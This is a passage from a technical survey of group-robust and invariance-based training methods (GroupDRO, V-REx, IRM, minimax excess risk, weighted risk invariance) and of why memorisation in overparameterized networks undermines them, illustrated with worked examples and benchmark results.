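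Much of GroupDRO's advantage over ERM in these tests may come from giving the rarer label more weight. Retraining the classifier with balanced classes, which needs no group labels in training, reached 61.5% to 63.1% on CivilComments and about 71% on CheXpert. GroupDRO's gains therefore do not show that protecting known groups also protects unknown ones.

### Inferring groups from a first model's errors

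When nobody has recorded the spurious attribute, an ordinary model's mistakes can substitute for it. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) first train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the same data, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times. The second stage is ordinary ERM on reweighted data, without a maximum over groups.

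On Waterbirds, the bird photographs described in the first section, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the first model's errors. The model misclassified 87.5% of that group. Replacing each error with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the errors are useful because of the groups they come from. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. All three methods used group labels for tuning, but only GroupDRO used them in training.

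| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The near-tie on CivilComments may partly reflect the coarse groups used to train GroupDRO. The test uses 16 overlapping groups, which GroupDRO cannot handle directly, so the researchers trained it on four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity.

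Colored MNIST shows why the repetition factor needs tuning. If the first model follows colour, its errors are the 15% of images where colour and label disagree. Repeating these images k times makes shape the best predictor only when k is between about 1.9 and 17. Below that range colour still predicts best, and above it the best rule is to predict the opposite of the label that colour suggests. GroupDRO with two groups, the errors and the rest, would select shape without a repetition factor, because the colour predictor's error rate is 1 on the first group and 0 on the second.

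Like DORO, Just Train Twice still needs validation data with group labels, which it uses to choose the repetition factor and the length of the first stage. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below tuned ERM. The labelled set can be small, since 119 validation images were enough on Waterbirds, though half as many gave only 76.0%. Gourabathina and colleagues found the same dependence when they tuned by worst-class accuracy. Just Train Twice was then only two points better than ERM on Waterbirds and clearly worse on CelebA and CivilComments.

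Updating the error set during the second stage also lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 88.6% with an update every 50. This may explain why CVaR, which reselects the worst examples at every step, improved so little over ERM on that dataset. Frequent regrouping makes more sense when the groups are meant to track difficulty. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training problems by how often the current model solves them, so a problem can change groups as the model improves.

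### Inferring groups from a violated invariance

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from a model trained with ERM. They hold it fixed and assign each training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments, adjusting these probabilities to maximize the model's IRM penalty. Then they train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, with IRM or GroupDRO.

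They prove that if the first model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance separates the examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it doesn't. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached a test accuracy of 68.4% with inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones. Given the reported errors of two to three points, the two are roughly tied, but IRM with inferred environments did not need the environment labels. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO with inferred environments had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for GroupDRO with the true groups.

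Liu, Hu and colleagues replace the single pass with a loop. Their method first clusters the examples so that the relation between features and label differs between clusters. It then selects features by minimising the mean risk plus a penalty on the variance of the risk gradients across clusters. V-REx uses a similar penalty, but on the variance of the risks themselves. The next clustering uses the features that the second step rejected, which separates the environments more sharply.

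In one simulation, a strong spurious correlation held in 95% of the training data and was reversed in the other 5%. The highest error over ten test environments was 0.608 for ERM, 0.613 for environment inference, 0.577 for one pass of the new method and 0.465 for its full loop. IRM with the true environment labels had 0.472. The new method selects among given variables, such as age or income, so it does not apply directly to pixels.

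### When inference fails

All of these methods need a way to tell the spurious feature from the stable one. In the pooled Colored MNIST data, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and nothing in those data shows which relation will change. Environment inference and Just Train Twice assume that the first model relies on the spurious feature.

Creager and colleagues tested this assumption by varying the label noise on Colored MNIST. Above 20% noise, ERM learned colour, and environment inference matched or outperformed IRM with the original environments. Below 10%, ERM learned shape and did well, but environment inference failed. The inferred split then separated the images by whether shape matched the label, as in the last row of the first table, so training on it penalised the stable feature. The method worked at every noise level when they programmed the first model to read only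 colour. The procedure can therefore harm performance when ERM already works, and it may not be possible to tell from the training data alone that this will happen.

Inference can also fail when the first model fits the training data too well. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes this risk for Just Train Twice. The first stage has to stop early because a model that makes no training errors leaves the error set empty.

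### Uncertainty within each environment

Even with correctly drawn groups, worst-group training protects only against changes in the groups' proportions. If one hospital's patients grow older, that hospital's own distribution changes, and the new distribution may not match any mixture of the old ones. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, therefore enlarge the set of test conditions to include every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of a group's data, and all mixtures of these distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move data points to turn one distribution into another.

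Searching this set directly is infeasible for neural networks, so the algorithm charges a price γ for moving points. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Change every training example by gradient ascent to raise its loss minus γ times the distance moved.
2. Update the group weights as in GroupDRO, using the average of these penalised losses in each group.
3. Take a gradient step on the parameters with the new weights.

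The researchers tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They formed six groups by combining race with the income label. They made education levels equally common in training but kept the natural distribution for testing, so the data within each group differed between the two. Worst-group accuracy was 0.08 for ERM, 0.56 for GroupDRO and 0.61 for the new method. Over ten runs, the standard deviations were 0.04 for GroupDRO and 0.06 for the new method, so the improvement is modest compared with the variation between runs. In further tests with education levels skewed in either direction, GroupDRO fell to between 0.40 and 0.45, while the new method stayed above 0.60, though this was with its best value of γ.

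The reported γ in the main test was 0.0001. With a penalty this small, the number and size of the ascent steps probably limit the changes more than γ does, so it is hard to say which distributions the trained model is protected against.

Sets of this kind suit moderate changes within a group, but they would not solve Colored MNIST with its original environments. In the version with one number for shape and one for colour, reversing the colour of 70% of the examples turns the first training environment into the test environment. A set large enough to include this change also includes reversing the shape of 70% of the examples, because both changes move the points equally far.

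## What happens when some environments are noisier than others?

In Colored MNIST, the shape predictor has equal error rates in the two training environments only because the dataset's makers flipped 25% of the labels in both. If they had flipped 20% in the first and 30% in the second, shape would have error rates of 0.20 and 0.30, with a variance of 0.0025. Colour's error rates would stay at 0.20 and 0.10, which have the same variance and a lower mean, so V-REx would select colour for every λ. GroupDRO selects colour in both versions.

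A predictor's risk in an environment has two parts:

R_e(f) = R_e* + [R_e(f) − R_e*]

Here R_e* is the lowest risk that any predictor in the model class can reach in environment e. It is high if the labels are noisy or the features carry little information. The term in brackets is the *excess risk*, also called regret, and it is the only part that training can reduce. GroupDRO and V-REx both compare the sums, so they treat a high risk the same way whether the environment is hard to predict or the model fits it badly. V-REx can therefore force a model to predict equally badly in every environment, including the less noisy ones.

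### A constant and a coin

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) give a small example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. One data source always yields 0.1, and the other yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, scored by squared loss.

| Estimate | Risk on constant | Risk on coin | Mean | Variance | Highest excess risk |
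|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.165 | 0.0156 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.255 | 0.00003 | 0.21 |

GroupDRO selects 0.6, which lowers the risk on the coin by 0.03 and raises the risk on the constant by 0.21. Most of the coin's risk is the variance of the toss, 0.25, which no estimate can remove. V-REx also selects 0.6 once λ exceeds about 5.8.

If the model can be any number, ERM selects 0.3, halfway between the two averages. GroupDRO selects 0.5, the coin's average. The constant has no effect on this choice because the risk on the coin is still higher there (0.25 against 0.16). V-REx reaches 0.5 at a λ of about 11, but as λ increases further it moves towards 0.6125, where both risks are 0.263, higher than the risk on either source at 0.5.

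### Label noise in the linear example

The linear example with one cause and one effect had constant noise in Y and varied the noise in X₂. Now let the noise in X₂ have variance 1 in both environments, and let the noise in Y have variance v, which is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other. The predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has the risk

R_v = (1 − a − b)² + v(1 − b)² + b².

The two risks are equal only if b = 1. The first term is then a², so the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk has a = 0 and b = 1, which means it uses the effect and ignores the cause. The causal predictor (a = 1, b = 0) has risks of 1 and 3, and V-REx penalises it for the difference.

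At finite λ, the V-REx solutions are those of the earlier example with b and 1 − b swapped. The last column of the table below gives the risk if v is 1 and the noise in X₂ rises to 100 at test time. The second row gives the solution that minimises the highest excess risk, a remedy discussed later.

| Predictor | b | Risk, v = 1 | Risk, v = 3 | Highest excess risk | Risk after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
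| ERM | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 44.6 |
| Minimax excess risk | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 41.9 |
| GroupDRO, and V-REx at λ = 8 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 56.3 |
| V-REx in the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Causal | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 1 |

Raising λ now moves the solution away from the causal predictor. GroupDRO's solution is off in the same direction, but only as far as b = 3/4, the best predictor for the noisier environment.

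Krueger and colleagues found the same kind of failure in simulations of linear models with causes and effects of Y. When only the noise in the effects varied between environments, V-REx learned nearly exact weights, with squared errors of 0.001 for the causes and 0.008 for the effects. When the noise in Y varied instead, its error for the effects rose to 19.2, against 0.10 for IRM. The weights on the causes stayed nearly correct, with an error of 0.04, although the calculation above predicts that they would not.

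IRM handles unequal noise better because it compares optimal classifiers instead of risks. The best coefficient on X₁ alone is 1 at either noise level, since noise in Y does not change the average of Y given its cause, X₁. The best coefficient on X₂ alone changes from 2/3 when v = 1 to 4/5 when v = 3, so IRM can detect that this relation is unstable.

### Subtracting the variance of Y

One fix is to subtract a baseline from each risk before comparing them. Krueger and colleagues tried the variance of Y, which is the risk of always predicting the mean. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's explained variance uses the same baseline. Subtracting it would work in the example above, where the variance of Y is v + 1, so the causal predictor's adjusted risk is −1 in both environments.

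In the simulations with noisy labels, the baseline reduced the error for the effects from 19.2 to 1.0 but raised the error for the causes from 0.04 to 0.77. It also raised the error for the causes from 0.001 to 0.82 in a setting where V-REx had worked without it.

That second result suggests why. If the label noise is constant, the baseline can matter only if the variance of Y changes for another reason, such as a wider spread in X₁. The baseline then removes variation that a good predictor explains. Suppose the variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y are both 1 in one environment and both 3 in the other. The causal predictor has adjusted risks of −1 and −3. Always guessing zero has an adjusted risk of 0 in both, and no predictor with equal adjusted risks in the two environments does better.

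The right baseline for finding the causal predictor is the noise variance v. But v is the risk of the best predictor that uses only the causes, so estimating it requires knowing which features are the causes.

### Minimax excess risk

Agarwal and Zhang subtract each environment's own lowest risk and minimise the largest remainder:

min over f of max over e of [R_e(f) − R_e*]

In the example with the constant and the coin, this selects 0.3 whether the model has two options or can be any number. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows what the subtraction removes in linear regression. A group's risk is the squared distance between the model's coefficients and the group's own best coefficients, scaled by the covariance of its features, plus the variance that remains unexplained. The subtraction removes this variance and leaves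 the scaled distance. The paper contrasts this with subtracting the risk of one common baseline predictor, which pulls the solution towards that baseline.

The guarantee is also better suited to unequal noise. Agarwal and Zhang prove that if one predictor is nearly the best in every environment, their method, with enough data, comes close to that predictor's risk in each environment separately. The corresponding bound for GroupDRO only ensures that the risk in any environment, even a quiet one, is not much higher than the risk in the noisiest. With squared loss and a convex class of predictors, the new method's estimation error can also shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with two distributions in which GroupDRO's error, measured by its own criterion, cannot shrink faster than 1/√n. The rates differ because a predictor's measured risk varies more from sample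 to sample than the difference between two predictors' risks measured on the same data.

The method does not identify causes. In the linear example it selects b = 0.65, close to ERM, and the causal predictor has the highest excess risk in the table. This is because excess risk is measured against the best predictor for each environment, which makes full use of X₂. The method corrects for unequal noise but, like GroupDRO, protects only against mixtures of the training environments.

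### Algorithms

The simplest procedure is to train a separate model on each environment, record its risk, and then run GroupDRO with these reference risks subtracted. An environment's weight then grows with its excess risk. Work on language-model pretraining uses the same procedure to weight kinds of text.

Agarwal and Zhang solve the second stage by repeated ERM. In each round, they train a model to completion on the weighted data, then update the weights as in GroupDRO, but with excess risks in place of losses. They then pick a model at random from all the rounds. Matching the statistical error takes on the order of n² rounds for n examples, which is far too many for large datasets. Mo and colleagues choose the weights at each gradient step by solving a small quadratic problem. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.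 They applied the method to kidney-transplant records from hundreds of centres.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace full retraining with single gradient steps. Their two-stage version needs on the order of m log m / ε² examples to get within ε of the best worst-case excess risk, the same order as the faster GroupDRO algorithms. It has to fix the number of steps in advance, though, and has no usable model until the second stage. A second version removes both restrictions by training m + 1 models side by side. Each round does the following:

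1. Draw one example from every environment.
2. Update each environment's own model on its example.
3. On the same examples, subtract the own model's loss from the shared model's loss.
4. Use these differences to update the environment weights, and use the weighted gradients to update the shared model.

The differences are biased at first because the environments' own models are still poor references. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks fast enough to leave the convergence rate almost unchanged. They also give a variant for environments of unequal size, in which the smallest environment does not limit the accuracy for a large one. All these guarantees assume convex risks, and the side-by-side version keeps a separate model for every environment in memory.

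### When excess risk chooses worse

Agarwal and Zhang include an example against their own method. Three predictors have these risks in two environments (they write 0.5 + ε where the table has 0.51):

| Predictor | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Excess 1 | Excess 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Uneven | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimax excess risk selects the uneven predictor because its largest excess risk is 0.50, compared with 0.51 for the balanced predictor. But the balanced predictor's risk is only 0.01 higher in the first environment and is less than half the uneven predictor's risk in the second. GroupDRO selects the balanced predictor, as does V-REx for every λ.

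The specialist causes the problem by setting a reference of zero in the first environment, which no acceptable predictor comes near. Agarwal and Zhang remark that overfitting can produce such references. If the specialist had memorised its training data and the lowest achievable risk there were 0.50, the balanced predictor would have excess risks of 0.01 and 0 and would win easily.

### Estimating the lowest risk

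R_e* has to be estimated, and both obvious estimates, a fitted model's training risk and its risk on new data, are biased. In ordinary linear regression with 50 normally distributed features and a noise variance of 3, R_e* is 3. With 100 training examples, the fitted model's average training risk is 3 × (1 − 50/100) = 1.5, and its average risk on new data is about 6.1. Using 1.5 as the reference makes the environment look badly fitted when it is only noisy, while using 6.1 can hide a real failure. In an environment with a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 examples, the same two estimates are 0.95 and 1.05. The method therefore needs enough data in every environment to train a good model there, plus held-out examples to score it. If a network can fit every environment's training labels perfectly, the training-risk estimates of R_e* are all zero and the method reduces to GroupDRO.

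*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where unequal references are unavoidable. Patients receive different combinations of medical tests, and all patients with the same combination form a group. For the same population, extra tests can lower the best achievable loss but not raise it, because a model can ignore them. Groups with few tests therefore tend to have higher losses, however well the model is trained. The paper's model gives each group its own encoder into a shared representation and uses one classifier for all groups.

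The procedure estimates the references by nested cross-validation. An inner round picks the best of 14 candidate models, and an outer round scores that model on patients not used to select or train it. The procedure then lowers each estimate by a margin for sampling error, because a reference that is too high would hide a group's excess loss. If every reference is wrong by the same amount, the solution provably does not change. In general, the worst excess loss is above its optimum by at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors in the references.

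The table compares GroupDRO with excess-loss training in the same architecture, without the extra terms that align the groups' representations. Worst-group excess loss is measured against known optima in the simulations and against the estimated references in the medical datasets.

| Data | Range of lowest losses | GroupDRO | Excess-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one test in common | 0.15 to 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
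| Same, with a group of 30 patients | 0.15 to 1.01 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Simulation, no test in common | 0.12 to 1.01 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| NHANES (US health survey) | 0.24 to 0.28 | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Fed-Heart (four hospitals) | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| EMBED (breast imaging) | 0.59 to 0.90 | 0.177 | 0.165 |

In the first simulation, the largest group has only very noisy tests. GroupDRO concentrates on that group and brings its loss within 0.02 of its optimum, while the rarest group, which has the most informative tests, stays 0.51 above its own optimum. Excess-loss training corrects this. When the rarest group has only 30 patients, it also has the highest raw loss, so both objectives concentrate on it and excess-loss training loses its advantage.

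The gains are small on the medical data, and excess-loss training is clearly worse on Fed-Heart. Konti and colleagues attribute this to unreliable references. The Swiss hospital has 123 patients, and the margin lowers its reference from 0.238 to 0.076, so it appears to have far more room for improvement than it probably has. Unreliable references cannot fully explain the result, because the same references define the reported excess loss. The model may also be overfitting to a small hospital with a large weight.

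The paper's main comparisons are more favourable to the full method, which has a worst-group loss of 1.05 on EMBED, against 2.4 to 3.7 for three other methods built for missing tests. But plain GroupDRO in the new architecture also reaches 1.05, so the improvement cannot be due to the excess loss.

### Environments with more hard inputs

Risks can also differ when the relation between the stable features and the label is identical everywhere, because one environment may contain more hard inputs than another. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) show in *Weighted Risk Invariance* that V-REx can then reject the invariant predictor even with unlimited data.

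Suppose the shape predictor misclassifies 10% of clearly written digits and 40% of badly written ones, and that 20% of digits are badly written in the first environment and 60% in the second. Its error rates are then 0.16 and 0.28, with a variance of 0.0036. A colour predictor with error rates of 0.20 and 0.10 has a lower mean and variance, so V-REx selects it for every λ.

Wong and colleagues repair the comparison by weighting each example by how common its stable features are in the *other* environment. In the first environment, clear digits have a share of 0.8 and a weight of 0.4, and bad ones have a share of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6. The weighted risk of the shape predictor is

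0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.08.

In the second environment the shares and weights are swapped, so their products and the weighted risk are the same as in the first. If predictions from colour are wrong equally often on clear and bad digits, their weighted risks are 0.088 and 0.044, and the difference shows the reliance on colour. The training objective is the sum of the ordinary risks, plus λ times the sum of the squared differences between weighted risks over all pairs of environments.

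Every predictor that ignores the spurious features passes this test. For the converse, Wong and colleagues prove a theorem for linear regression in which the spurious features are noisy effects of the label. If there are more environments than spurious features, and the weighted environments are not degenerate, any linear predictor with equal weighted risks gives the spurious features no weight. (Weights of zero everywhere would be degenerate, since every predictor would pass.)

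The method assumes that the label noise for a given input is the same in every environment. It would not help in the linear example above, where X₁ has the same distribution in both environments but the noise in Y differs between them at every value of X₁. Weighting by X₁ leaves the causal predictor's risks in a ratio of 1 to 3.

To test the method, Wong and colleagues made two variants of Colored MNIST. In both, the share of flipped labels depends on the digit. In the second, the environments also contain different proportions of each digit. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

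| Method | Same digit proportions | Different digit proportions |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1 | 74.7 |

V-REx lost nine points when the proportions differed, while the weighted method lost almost nothing. IRM also declined. In principle it should work despite unequal difficulty, but Wong and colleagues found in a toy example that it needs many more samples under such shifts. They selected all the models using validation data from the test environment, so the accuracies show what each method can reach under favourable tuning. On five collections of real images, average accuracies ranged from 60.1% to 62.5%, with the weighted method highest and ERM at 62.0%. Unequal difficulty may therefore matter less in those images than in the constructed data.

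The weights are hard to compute in practice because they depend on the stable features, which the method is trying to find. The algorithm alternates between estimating how common each learned representation is in each environment and retraining the predictor with the resulting weights. Wong and colleagues give no guarantee that this converges. Where the environments have no inputs in common, the weights are zero and the objective reduces to ERM.

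## Why do both objectives fail in networks that fit the training data perfectly?

GroupDRO and V-REx choose between predictors by comparing their training risks, so they can't distinguish between predictors whose training risks are all close to zero. Large neural networks often have training risks this low. These *overparameterized* models can fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and may still do well on average on new data from the same source.

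The mean, maximum and variance of the risks vanish together. If m groups have a mean risk of ε, the largest risk is at most mε and the variance is at most (m − 1)ε², because no risk is negative. With four groups and a mean of 0.001, the maximum is at most 0.004 and the variance at most 0.000003. (ERM averages over examples, so its average loss must also be small compared with the smallest group's share of the data. If that share is 1.2%, an average loss of ε still allows the group a loss of up to 86ε.)

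Very different networks can fit the training data perfectly. On the bird photographs described earlier, one network might recognise the birds, while another might follow the background and memorise the roughly 240 training images where the background is misleading. Neither makes any training errors, but the second will misclassify many new photographs of waterbirds on land. The two networks score almost equally on all three objectives, so which one training produces depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the path that training takes.

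### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem on three datasets, which have since become standard tests of worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
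| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |

To make Waterbirds, the researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean, a lake or a forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds have a background that matches their habitat, but in the validation and test sets only half do. The other two datasets keep their natural proportions.

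For the images they fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, and for the text BERT, a pretrained language model. Worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | GroupDRO | CelebA: ERM | GroupDRO | MultiNLI: ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
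| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, every model classified at least 99% of its worst group's training examples correctly. The low test accuracies therefore come from poor generalization to new examples from that group. GroupDRO uses only the training loss, which doesn't measure this failure.

Sagawa and colleagues write that GroupDRO brought no improvement in this setting, but on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Sampling error in the test set probably doesn't explain the gain, since similar Waterbirds models in the same paper have standard deviations below two points. Krueger and colleagues cite the Waterbirds result as evidence that the input distribution can affect what a network learns even when it reaches 100% training accuracy. This may be because a correctly classified image still has a small positive loss, so the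 objectives can still differ at perfect accuracy. GroupDRO does not reliably produce such a gain, however, since it gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI.

### Why regularization helps GroupDRO and harms ERM

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to keep the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One way to do this is an ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. The usual multiple for ResNet-50 is 0.0001, and they raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. They also tried seven stronger penalties on BERT, with multiples between 0.01 and 10, but these did not help. Early stopping has a similar effect to an ℓ2 penalty. They trained for one pass through the images instead of 300 (Waterbirds) or 50 (CelebA), and for three passes through the text instead of 20.

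When a network cannot fit all the training data, the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Under ERM, the errors fall mostly on the rare group, because its 56 images contribute only 1.2% of the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM reached 97.6% average training accuracy but only 35.7% on the worst group, while GroupDRO reached 97.5% on the worst group.

Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy within each group. Under GroupDRO, high worst-group accuracy in training then carries over to the test set, while average accuracy falls by at most three points. Under ERM, the low training accuracy on the rare group carries over instead. The same regularization can therefore raise worst-group accuracy under GroupDRO and lower it under ERM.

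Simple upweighting, which gives all groups equal weight, also works much better with regularization. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each method, upweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. ERM reached 63.7% and 47.8%, and GroupDRO 91.4% and 88.9%. On these image datasets, most of GroupDRO's gain over ERM came from balancing the groups, and a smaller part from adapting the weights during training. On MultiNLI, the language task mentioned earlier, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM.

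### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalize worse than large ones. In the regularized GroupDRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to each group's training risk, and they minimise

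max over g of [R_g + C/√n_g],

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant to tune. The square root follows the usual form of generalization bounds, in which the gap shrinks as a group grows.

On Waterbirds, C = 2 gave the best validation result. The added term is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so the two groups' adjusted losses are equal when the small group's training loss is about 0.23 lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. With C = 4, the correction was too strong, and the large groups did worse as the small ones improved.

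The same terms would have no effect in ERM, where they only add a constant to the average, but they would affect V-REx because they change which training risks count as equal. Tuning C requires a reliable estimate of worst-group accuracy on validation data. This is easy on Waterbirds because its validation set is balanced, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

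### What memorisation does to the V-REx penalty

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with plain ERM and tracked the V-REx and IRM penalties without including them in the loss. Both penalties still fell, given enough training time. Colour predicts the label for 85% of the training images, and no general rule does better, so a training accuracy above 85% means the network is memorising individual images. As it memorises them, the risks in both environments approach zero, and so does the difference between them.

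The V-REx penalty loses its influence as the risks converge, because the gradient weights approach equality. With two environments and λ = 100, risks of 0.02 and 0.01 give weights of 1 and 0, but risks of 0.0002 and 0.0001 give weights of 0.505 and 0.495, which are close to the equal weights of ERM.

A strong penalty can therefore be applied too late as well as too early. Krueger and colleagues got the best test accuracy when they raised the penalty just as the gap between training and validation accuracy began to grow. Their validation data had the same average link between colour and label as the training data, so finding this moment does not require data from the test environment. But they derived the rule from these same Colored MNIST runs and note that it still needs testing on another task.

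### Why reweighting does not change where training ends

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of the test images, while networks trained with the same class weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%.

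A small linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose it has three features, which stand for shape, colour and a quirk of one particular image, and the training set has two images, both with label 1:

- a typical image with features (1, 1, 0)
- an exception with features (1, −1, 1), where colour points the wrong way and the quirk is present

The coefficients (1, 0, 0) use shape alone and fit both images perfectly. But with squared loss, each gradient step adds multiples of the images' feature lists to the coefficients. If training starts from zero, the coefficients have the form p(1, 1, 0) + r(1, −1, 1), and only p = 1/2 and r = 1/3 fit both labels. Training therefore ends at (0.83, 0.17, 0.33), so the model partly relies on colour and partly memorises the quirk. It predicts 0.67 instead of 1 for a new exception without the quirk. The weights on the two images affect how fast p and r reach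 their final values, but not the values themselves.

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study methods that train on a weighted average of the losses, including GroupDRO and CVaR, even if the weights change during training. They prove that if the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero, a linear model with squared loss ends at a point that depends only on the examples and the starting point. They do not discuss V-REx, but its steps are also weighted sums of gradients, so the argument applies to it too, even with negative weights, provided that training drives all the losses to zero.

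The result extends to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. With enough width, the reweighted network and the ERM network give nearly the same output on every test input. A weak ℓ2 penalty doesn't change this. If the regularized network's training loss still falls below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order √ε. A penalty makes a real difference only if it worsens the fit to the training data, as the strong penalties of Sagawa and colleagues did.

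In classification, the usual logistic loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the parameters never converge. In a linear model, however, their direction does converge, and so does the boundary between the classes. An example's margin z is its output, with the sign chosen so that positive is correct. For large z, the logistic loss is about e^(−z). Multiplying this by a weight w gives e^(−(z − log w)), which has the same effect as reducing the margin by log w. For a weight of 256, the reduction is 5.5. As the margins grow without limit, this fixed reduction matters less and less, and the boundary approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the weights.

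This convergence can be slow. Byrd and Lipton found that the predictions often started to converge only long after the network had reached perfect training accuracy. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) found that weights affect the speed of convergence on linearly separable data. A small project, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect of the weights faded on separable synthetic data, and that the weights had an influence early in training on photographs.

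Some training choices can preserve the effect of the weights. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an ℓ2 penalty restored part of this effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Their explanation is that only the ℓ2 penalty discourages large parameters. The weights also kept some influence in residual networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. ResNet-50 uses both batch normalization and a weak ℓ2 penalty, which may have contributed to GroupDRO's gain on Waterbirds under standard training. Neither can fully explain the gain, since the same network showed none on CelebA.

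Another remedy is to change the loss. If the loss falls with the margin z as 1/z^α instead of exponentially, multiplying it by w has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α). This factor stays the same however large the margin becomes, so the weights still affect the final boundary. Others had proposed such losses for fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues recommend them and show that the approach extends to changing weights, as long as these converge to positive values.

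The theory assumes very wide networks that stay close to their starting point. It also assumes that training continues indefinitely, so it does not rule out the benefit from early stopping that Sagawa and colleagues found.

### Which examples the network has to memorise

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging a network beyond the size at which it fits all the training data could raise the test error on minority groups while lowering the average error. They observed this in simulations and on two image datasets. A larger network has room to learn more features, but they argue that training tends to find solutions that memorise fewer examples. If a spurious feature already fits most of the data, the solution that memorises the fewest examples may be to use that feature and memorise the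 exceptions.

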